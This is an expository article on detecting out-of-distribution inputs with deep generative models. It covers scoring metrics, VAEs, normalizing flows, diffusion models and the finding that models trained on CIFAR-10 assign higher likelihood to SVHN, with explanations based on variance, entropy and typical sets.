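# Out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models: likelihood, reconstruction and synthetic outliers

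## What out-of-distribution detection is and which generative models it uses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Most models return an answer for every input, often with high confidence even when the input is unfamiliar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, dates the name to 2017. Some of the work since then uses generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data well enough to produce new examples or to estimate how probable a given example is.

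In a typical case from driving, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, trained an object detector on BDD-100k, a collection of road scenes. An object detector is a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture and names them. This one's categories included cars, stop signs and other things common on roads, but no moose. When shown a moose, it labelled the animal as one of its known categories with high confidence. The network's last step, the softmax, produces probabilities that sum to one over the known classes, so none is left for "none of these". A car's designers would want a warning and a handover to the driver instead. A detector can also fail by drawing no box around the animal at all, and Montoya (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, argues that the usual tests for object detectors hide this.

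### What counts as out-of-distribution

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of "a different distribution" in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if some region holds almost all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a model trained on pictures of animals. In their image benchmarks, class labels determine how to treat doubtful cases, so a blurry photograph of a dog counts as ID because "dog" is a known class.

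That choice is a convention, and some applications need a different one. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. Most research aims to detect semantic shift, but a hospital may want its model to reject any scan that differs from the training data, whatever the diagnosis. The distinction is especially awkward for generative models trained on unlabelled images. They have no information about classes, so they have no built-in tendency to rate a new species as more unusual than a blurred image.

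OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a model of cats and dogs, foxes would be near-OOD and houses far-OOD. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also counts dog breeds missing from the training set as OOD, so what qualifies depends on how broadly one defines the term. Difficulty is less simple to rank in object detection, where Montoya found that detectors locate near-OOD objects more easily than far-OOD ones but also mistake near-OOD objects for known ones more often.

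Several related tasks use the same methods. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one category and checks only whether an input deviates from it. Surveys disagree about its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as training on normal samples only, whereas *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes it as starting from unfiltered data that may already contain a few anomalies. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to identify known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones, which is nearly the same problem as OOD detection for classifiers. The main difference is in how methods are tested. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, training on some classes and holding back the rest, while OOD researchers keep the training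 set whole and use other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs.

Detecting OOD inputs is also different from detecting the inputs a model will get wrong. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods of estimating a model's uncertainty and found that the methods ranked quite differently on OOD detection than on spotting avoidable error.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

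Nearly every detector works in two steps. It computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for the input $x$, higher when the input looks less like the training data, and then compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) \ge \lambda .$$

A common way to set $\lambda$ is to choose the value at which 95% of ID inputs pass. In theory, the best possible score is the ratio $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ of the two probability densities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score misses fewer OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Paplhám and colleagues use this ratio as their reference point. In practice, nobody knows the numerator because OOD inputs could be anything.

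Papers mostly report two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, and it does not require a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs.

Suppose five ID images receive the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five OOD images the scores 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD image at 4 outscores three ID images, those at 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those at 9 and 10 outscore all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. For FPR95, the threshold must be just above 8 to accept all five ID images, since accepting four would be only 80%. The OOD images at 4, 6 and 7 are then wrongly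 accepted as ID, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

One ID image with a score of 8 causes most of the high FPR95. If it scored 5.5 instead, FPR95 would fall to 20%, while the AUROC would rise only to 0.92. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC but a false positive rate so high that few people would want to deploy it.

Papers also differ in which inputs they call "positive". *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, as in the definition of FPR95 above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Under that definition, the original ten scores give an FPR95 of 40% instead of 60%. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

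Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs. If the two groups of five images swapped scores, the AUROC would be 0.16. Those scores would still carry information, because reversing their sign would bring the AUROC back to 0.84. But one can only know to reverse the sign after seeing the OOD inputs, and the reversal would invert the ordering for any other kind of OOD input that the detector had ranked correctly.

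### The generative models

The simplest relevant model is the autoencoder, which strictly speaking does not generate anything. An encoder $e$ compresses the input to a short latent code, a decoder $d$ rebuilds the input from that code, and training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

An autoencoder does not assign a probability to its input. Decoding a random code also usually produces nothing meaningful, because training imposes no order on the space of codes.

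A variational autoencoder (VAE) repairs this by making both halves probabilistic. It assumes that a latent code $z$ comes from a simple distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, and that the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over inputs. The likelihood of $x$, meaning the probability density the model assigns to it, would then require an integral over every possible code, which is out of reach for a neural decoder. Training therefore maximises a lower bound:

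$$\log p(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the input $x$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that deviate from the simple distribution. Under Gaussian assumptions, the first term reduces to an autoencoder's reconstruction loss (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). A detector can therefore use either the VAE's bound or its reconstruction.

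Autoregressive models avoid the integral altogether. They put the input's values in a fixed order and predict each from those before it, so that the likelihood is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this to images, row by row and pixel by pixel. For each colour value their networks output a probability for every one of the 256 possible levels. The same paper introduced PixelCNN, a faster convolutional version. The likelihood is exact, and the network can compute all the factors for a given image in parallel, though it has to generate new images one value at a time.

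A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps data to simple noise. Its likelihood is also exact and follows from the rule for changing variables in a density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right| .$$

The first term is the density of the latent code $f(x)$ under the noise distribution, and the second corrects for stretching by $f$. If $f$ doubles the spacing between neighbouring points on a line, a small interval around $x$ holds the probability of a latent interval twice as wide, so the density at $x$ is twice the noise density at $f(x)$. Requiring $f$ to be invertible limits the choice of network, because the code must have as many dimensions as the input and only certain designs allow the determinant to be computed efficiently.

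Diffusion models start from deliberate damage. A noising process mixes the clean input with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t \varepsilon ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\beta_t$ grows as $t$ runs from clean data to pure noise. A network called the denoiser, $D(x_t, t)$, learns to estimate the clean input by minimising the average of $\lVert D(x_t,t) - x \rVert^2$ over images, noise samples and noise levels. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, set out this training loss and take it as a ready-made OOD score: add noise to a test image, denoise it, and measure how far the result lies from the original. To generate new images, the model begins with noise and removes it in many small steps.

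A diffusion model's likelihood takes more work. An ideal denoiser also reveals the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which is

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t D(x_t,t) - x_t}{\beta_t^2} .$$

Statisticians call this gradient "the score", an unlucky coincidence with the OOD score. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, described the noising as a continuous random process with drift $\mu(x,t)$ and noise strength $g(t)$. They showed that an ordinary differential equation, with no randomness in it, carries the data through exactly the same sequence of distributions:

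$$\frac{dx}{dt} = h(x,t) = \mu(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x).$$

Following this equation from an image to noise amounts to running a normalizing flow in infinitely many small steps, as *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) makes explicit. The sum of all the small volume corrections becomes an integral,

$$\log p(x) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot h(x_t,t)\, dt ,$$

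with $x_T$ the noise at which the path ends. Some authors list diffusion models as having exact likelihoods and others as having only a bound. Both are right: the variational form of the training objective gives a bound, like a VAE's, while the differential equation gives an exact value for the distribution it defines, up to numerical error. The equation is much slower to use, because a solver has to call the network repeatedly for each image.

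### Bits per dimension

Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number $D$ of input values:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} .$$

Bits per dimension is the number of bits per colour value that a lossless compression scheme built on the model would need, apart from a small overhead. A lower number means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels needs 8 bits for each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, van den Oord and colleagues listed 4.70 for a multivariate Gaussian and reported 3.14 for PixelCNN and 3.00 for their best recurrent network. Song and colleagues reached 2.99 with a diffusion model four years later.

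Those figures include both probabilities of discrete pixel values and densities over continuous ones. They are comparable because researchers add uniform noise to the pixels before fitting a density, a step that *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) justifies. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to large differences in probability. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension over 3,072 values comes to about 307 bits, so the model assigns one image about $2^{307}$ times the probability of the other.

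### The datasets

A handful of image collections recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100: photographs in the same format, in a hundred other classes.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.
- MNIST: small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- FashionMNIST: greyscale images of clothing in MNIST's format.
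- ImageNet: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, often shrunk to 32 or 64 pixels a side for generative models.

An experiment takes one collection as ID and one or more of the others as OOD. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as near-OOD because they too show distinct objects. They first removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet whose content overlapped with CIFAR's. MNIST, SVHN, and sets of textures and scenes count as far-OOD. With ImageNet as ID, little is clearly foreign to its thousand classes, so they sorted the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them and counted the hardest as near-OOD.

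### Three ways to use a generative model

The most direct way to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs with a generative model is to score each input by its negative log-likelihood, $S(x) = -\log p(x)$. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that this score is optimal if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed over the input space. The ideal score is the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution (ID) density, and under this assumption the unknown numerator is constant. Real OOD inputs are not uniformly distributed, and deep generative models often give them higher likelihoods than ID inputs.

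Reconstruction-based detectors don't need a likelihood. They have an autoencoder, VAE or diffusion model reproduce the input and use the reconstruction error as the OOD score. This assumes that the model reproduces new ID inputs as precisely as its training data and fails to do so for OOD inputs, as Salehi and colleagues spell out for autoencoders. Either assumption can fail, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison gives a large error even for a perfect copy shifted by one pixel.

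Likelihood and reconstruction methods need no class labels, and both compute the OOD score from the generative model. Synthetic-outlier methods instead use the generative model during training to produce artificial OOD examples. A classifier learns to be uncertain about these examples while it learns its ordinary task, and its output gives the OOD score at test time. The artificial examples can be complete images or feature vectors. VOS, a method by Du and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors from a late layer of the classifier, then samples low-probability points from these Gaussians. Its generative model consists of one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix.

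## Using likelihood as the score, and how it fails

Christopher Bishop proposed scoring inputs by their probability density in 1994, before deep generative models existed. His paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, addressed companies' reluctance to use neural networks when it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. One likely source of errors was novel input, which differs significantly from the training data. Bishop described a procedure for measuring an input's novelty and demonstrated it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

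Low density is a different warning sign from low confidence. In *Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) describes the "reject option", where a classifier leaves the decision to a human expert if its largest class probability falls below a threshold. This catches inputs where the known classes overlap, but not a moose that an object detector confidently labels as one of its known categories. Bishop therefore lists the distribution of the input data as a separate influence on reliability.

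The density rule flags $x$ as OOD when its density $p(x)$ under a model of the training inputs falls below a threshold, for example one set so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions hold 95%. With a bell curve, one such region keeps both tails and leaves out a thin slice at the centre.

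Bishop's case for the density rule rests on the assumption that Järve and colleagues later used in their proof, that novel inputs are uniformly distributed. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is novel and that these have constant density $c$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha c}{\alpha c + (1-\alpha)\,p(x)} ,$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $p(x) < \alpha c/(1-\alpha)$. Thresholding the density is then the best possible decision, provided both kinds of mistake cost the same.

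Bishop's rule needs a good estimate of $p(x)$, which is hard to get for images because the density is over thousands of pixel values. Some deep generative models seemed to provide one. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, note that generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, have no tractable likelihood. Normalizing flows and autoregressive models do give exact likelihoods, so applying the rule takes only a trained model and a threshold. Researchers were still recommending this approach at a panel discussion in December 2017. A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*.

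### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow that Kingma and Dhariwal had published earlier in 2018. They used a version small enough for one GPU. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean higher likelihood. The smaller version reached 3.46 on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for the full-size original, so it was a competitive model of its training data. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, then measured the likelihood of images that neither copy had seen.

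| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD test images (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single constant value (mid-grey; black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN (house numbers) than to either CIFAR-10 test images or its own training images. The gap between the two test sets is 3.464 − 2.389 = 1.075 bits per dimension, which over 3,072 dimensions is about 3,302 bits, or 2,290 nats (natural-log units). An SVHN image with the average log-likelihood for its dataset therefore has about $e^{2290}$, or roughly $10^{994}$, times the density of a CIFAR-10 image with the average for its dataset. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, with 784 dimensions, the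 gap is about 611 nats.

Histograms of the individual likelihoods showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher values than CIFAR-10's, so a few extreme images could not explain the averages. The CIFAR-10 model also modelled house numbers surprisingly well. A Glow trained on SVHN itself reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, only a third of a bit per dimension better than the CIFAR-10 model.

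The same thing happened with other training sets. A Glow trained on CelebA's faces gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the faces. One trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher ones. But the effect disappeared when the training and test datasets were swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, as Bishop's rule requires, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Anyone who had tested only in that direction would have concluded that the method works.

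Other models behave the same way as Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same result in RealNVP, an earlier flow, and in PixelCNN and a VAE, on both FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. These models compute likelihood in very different ways. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in the same year. The failure also occurs in models newer than those of 2018. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on CIFAR-10 by flow matching, in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise to data. The flow's likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.105.

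In the last two rows of the table, a uniform grey square gets the highest likelihood of any image tested on the CIFAR-10 model. Random pixels get 15.773 bits per dimension, nearly twice the 8 bits that a uniform distribution over the 256 levels would need. A likelihood detector would therefore easily reject random noise but accept a blank image as in-distribution.

Two simple remedies failed. Stopping training earlier could have helped if the problem arose only late in training, but SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five Glows from different random starting points and averaged their densities, as a crude substitute for averaging over all plausible parameter settings. The histograms barely changed. An average of five densities is always at least a fifth of the largest, so averaging could have lowered SVHN's likelihood substantially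 only if all five models had assigned it a low density.

### Latent density and volume

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, the log density of the latent code and the log of the volume change, so one can check which of them favours the wrong dataset. In Glow the volume change comes partly from affine coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and computes

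$$y_1 = e^{s(x_2)} \odot x_1 + t(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and neural networks compute the scaling $s$ and the shift $t$ from the second half. The layer is easy to invert, since $x_2$ passes through unchanged and gives back $s$ and $t$. Its log volume change is the sum of the entries of $s(x_2)$, which varies from image to image.

For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the latent term mostly ranked the datasets correctly, with slightly lower density for the codes of SVHN images than for those of CIFAR-10 images. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN and outweighed this difference.

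There was also a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term. Training maximises it along with the latent density, which rewards the flow for being sensitive to small changes in the input. Researchers usually penalise such sensitivity to help a network generalise. The problem could also grow with dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues copied the coordinates of a two-dimensional toy dataset to make versions with up to 100 dimensions, and trained a flow on each. As the dimension rose, the latent term became more negative and the volume term more positive. The published code for Glow limits the volume term by replacing the exponential scaling with a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1, so the coupling layers can only shrink volumes. This change did not fix the failure on OOD images either.

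To isolate the volume term, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift but never scale. The only remaining volume change came from Glow's 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the colour channels at every pixel with the same matrix. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, these contribute

$$H W \sum_k \log \lvert \det U_k \rvert ,$$

where $U_k$ is the matrix in the $k$-th layer. This number is the same for every image, so it cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still received a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's training images.

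The failure therefore does not require the volume term. In the constant-volume flow, the whole difference in likelihood must come from the latent density, which ranked the datasets correctly in the ordinary Glow. With a Gaussian latent distribution, codes closer to the origin have higher density, so this flow must map house numbers, on average, to codes closer to the origin than those of its training images.

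### The second-order expansion

A one-dimensional case makes it easier to see how this can happen. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) takes training data from a standard normal distribution and OOD data from a narrower one with the same mean and standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Under the true training density, the average log density is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for ID data}, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 \ \text{ for OOD data}.$$

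The OOD data score higher whenever $\varepsilon < 1$, because they cluster around the peak. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the advantage is 0.495 nats. Over 3,072 such independent dimensions, it would add up to about 1,520 nats, even though the model is perfect.

Nalisnick and colleagues asked whether something similar holds for images. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution, $q$ the OOD distribution and $p$ the model. The OOD data get the higher average log-likelihood when $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]$ is positive. To estimate this difference, they approximated $\log p$ by a quadratic function around a point $x_0$:

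$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top A\,(x-x_0) ,$$

with $g$ the gradient of $\log p$ at $x_0$ and $A$ its matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. Averaging over each distribution and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx g^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_q[x] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big\{A\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\} ,$$

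where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices around $x_0$.

They then assumed that both datasets have the same mean and took $x_0$ to be that mean, which removes the gradient term. The means are only roughly equal. SVHN's pixel means all fall within the range of CIFAR-10's, but the two datasets' means for a single pixel value can differ by nearly 38 of the 256 levels. They also treated both covariance matrices as diagonal, as if pixel values were uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

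For the constant-volume flow, the curvature simplifies. The volume term does not depend on $x$, so its second derivatives vanish. The derivation also sets the relevant second derivatives of the flow itself to zero, on the grounds that shifts do not stretch anything. That is a further simplification, because the flow computes each shift from other parts of the image with a neural network. What remains is

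$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx -\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2} \sum_{c=1}^{3} \alpha_c^2\,\big(V_{q,c} - V_{p^*,c}\big) .$$

Here $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian, $\alpha_c$ combines the convolution weights for colour channel $c$, and $V_{q,c}$ and $V_{p^*,c}$ are the variances of the two datasets in that channel, summed over all pixel positions. Take SVHN as $q$ and CIFAR-10 as $p^*$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Nalisnick and colleagues measured variances of 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10 in the first channel, 52.7 and 59.2 in the second, and 53.6 and 68.1 in the third. The estimated difference in average log-likelihood is then

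$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\Big[12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\Big] .$$

SVHN has the smaller variance in all three channels, so every difference $V_{q,c} - V_{p^*,c}$ is negative and the minus sign in front of the sum makes the total positive. Training can change the weights, but they enter only as squares, so the total is at least zero for any parameters. It equals zero only in degenerate cases, such as an infinitely wide latent distribution. Replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave distribution, such as the Laplace or logistic, would not change the sign, because their log-densities also curve downwards.

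If the approximation is sound, neither more training nor an ensemble of models that all share the same sign can remove the problem. This agrees with the two experiments in which the gap stayed steady during training and the five-model ensemble failed, although both used the ordinary Glow with scaling layers.

### "Sits inside of"

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two have roughly the same mean but SVHN has less variance. Pixel by pixel, SVHN's house numbers are closer to the average CIFAR-10 image than many CIFAR-10 images are, even if they don't resemble any particular training image.

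This account explains the asymmetry. If SVHN is the training set, the variance differences change sign and the formula predicts a lower likelihood for CIFAR-10. The account also fits the ImageNet experiment, where SVHN received the largest boost in likelihood from the ImageNet model. Of the datasets compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, with nearly overlapping means.

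In a more direct test, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN by "graying" the images. They moved each pixel value towards 128, the middle of the scale, which lowers the contrast but leaves the objects where they were. The likelihood of both datasets rose. Taken to its limit, graying turns every image into the constant grey square that scored 0.589. A detector based on this likelihood would rate a grayed photograph as more in-distribution than the original.

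They suggested that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than the meaning of an image. They did not call this a defect in the models, since it might be a fundamental limitation of likelihoods in high dimensions. They advised caution in using such models to filter inputs until researchers understood the behaviour better.

### Limits of the analysis

The expansion shows less than the experiments do. Its final formula applies only to constant-volume flows. In an ordinary Glow, the volume term has its own curvature, whose sign is not known in advance, and PixelCNN and VAEs have likelihoods of a different form. The formula also predicts only the direction of a likelihood gap. Nalisnick and colleagues left the weights $\alpha_c$ as unknown constants, so their calculation does not show how much of the gap the variances account for.

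The approximation is also local. A quadratic function can describe $\log p$ well near the mean image, but real photographs lie far from the mean, where the curvature may be different. The expansion won't capture any fine structure that the density has around real images.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) tested this by adding a very small amount of Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet the ranking reversed completely, with the noisy SVHN images now receiving lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, the increase in variance is about 0.04 per channel, while the datasets differ by 6.5 to 14.5, so the formula would predict a change of less than one per cent in the gap.

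Kim and Yoon found the same sensitivity with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. They added noise with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.02 to SVHN images, and the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. Variance can still matter, as the graying test shows, but it alone cannot explain why Glow assigns higher likelihood to clean SVHN images than to its training data. Kim and Yoon attribute this to the lower entropy of the SVHN images, which is one of several competing explanations.

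## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it affects every average log-likelihood. If a model $p$ scores inputs from a distribution $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) .$$

Here $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$ is the entropy of the inputs, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \Vert p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p(x)]$ measures how badly the model describes them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this textbook identity to explain why likelihood fails on images. Unfamiliar inputs have a large KL term, which lowers their likelihood, but low entropy raises it again. If $p^*$ is the training distribution, OOD inputs score higher on average whenever

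$$H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) < H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\Vert\, p) .$$

For a perfect model the last term is zero, and the inequality can still hold.

### Entropy against misfit

The earlier Gaussian example shows how. The model fits a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions perfectly, and the OOD data have a standard deviation of 0.1. In nats:

| | ID data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
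| Entropy | 4,359 | −2,715 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 5,553 |
| Average log-likelihood | −4,359 | −2,838 |

The KL term lowers the average log-likelihood of the OOD data by 5,553 nats, but their entropy is 7,074 nats lower than that of the ID data (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative), so their average log-likelihood is about 1,520 nats higher. The log-likelihood of ID samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072/2}$, or about 39 nats, which puts the OOD average about 39 standard deviations above the ID average.

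Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also showed when OOD inputs receive higher likelihoods almost every time rather than just on average. If the average gap in log-likelihood is $\mu$ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, Chebyshev's inequality implies that a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random ID input with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. For the two Gaussians, this bound exceeds 99.9%.

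For images, they argued that CIFAR-10 is more complex than SVHN and so presumably has higher entropy. This fits the one-way failure and the very high likelihood of blank images. They did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the results for Glow allow a rough estimate of each. A model's bits per dimension on a dataset can't be lower than the dataset's entropy. Glows trained on their own data reached 3.464 on CIFAR-10 and 2.057 on SVHN. If those were the entropies, SVHN's lower entropy would reduce its bits per dimension by 1.407 relative to CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 model's poorer fit to house numbers would add back only 0.332. But 3.464 is too high to be CIFAR-10's entropy, since a later diffusion model reached 2.99. At least 0.47 of Glow's 3.464 therefore comes from misfit to its own training distribution, which also widens the gap in SVHN's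 favour.

Entropy can also explain why faint noise reverses the ranking, which pixel variance could not. In a smooth image, neighbouring pixels nearly determine one another, so the distribution of such images is very thin in many directions. If its standard deviation in one direction is 0.001, adding noise with standard deviation 0.01 raises the variance by only 0.0001, but makes the distribution ten times as wide in that direction and adds 2.3 nats of entropy. A thousand such directions would add 2,300 nats, about the size of Glow's log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

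However, the noise experiments do not isolate entropy, because adding noise to house numbers also makes them less like the training images, which may raise the KL term. Kim and Yoon then tested Glows trained on different datasets, using pure Gaussian noise as the OOD data and gradually increasing its strength. The AUROC rose at lower noise strengths for the SVHN model than for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, as the datasets' entropies would suggest. But the CelebA model behaved like the SVHN model, although CelebA's entropy is comparable to CIFAR-10's. Kim and Yoon concluded that entropy differences alone cannot explain the pattern.

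### The typical set

The density of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian is highest at the origin, where the log density is 1,536 nats above that of an average sample. Yet almost all samples lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the origin, and their distances have a standard deviation of only 0.7. This is because probability is density times volume, and there is very little volume near the origin. Halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by $2^{3072}$. The OOD samples lie about 5.5 from the origin, where the density is high but the model would practically never generate a sample.

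The shell is the Gaussian's typical set. For data with $D$ independent dimensions and an entropy of $h$ per dimension, this is the set of inputs that satisfy

$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{D} \log p(x) - h \right| \le \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the set contains more than 99.9% of the Gaussian's samples. The OOD samples miss the average by 0.495 per dimension and fall outside it.

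In 2018 and 2019, Hyunsun Choi, Eric Nalisnick and their colleagues suggested that images of house numbers might have high density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 but lie in a region of negligible probability. If so, the mistake is to assume that high density means an input is familiar, and a test should also reject inputs whose likelihood is too high.

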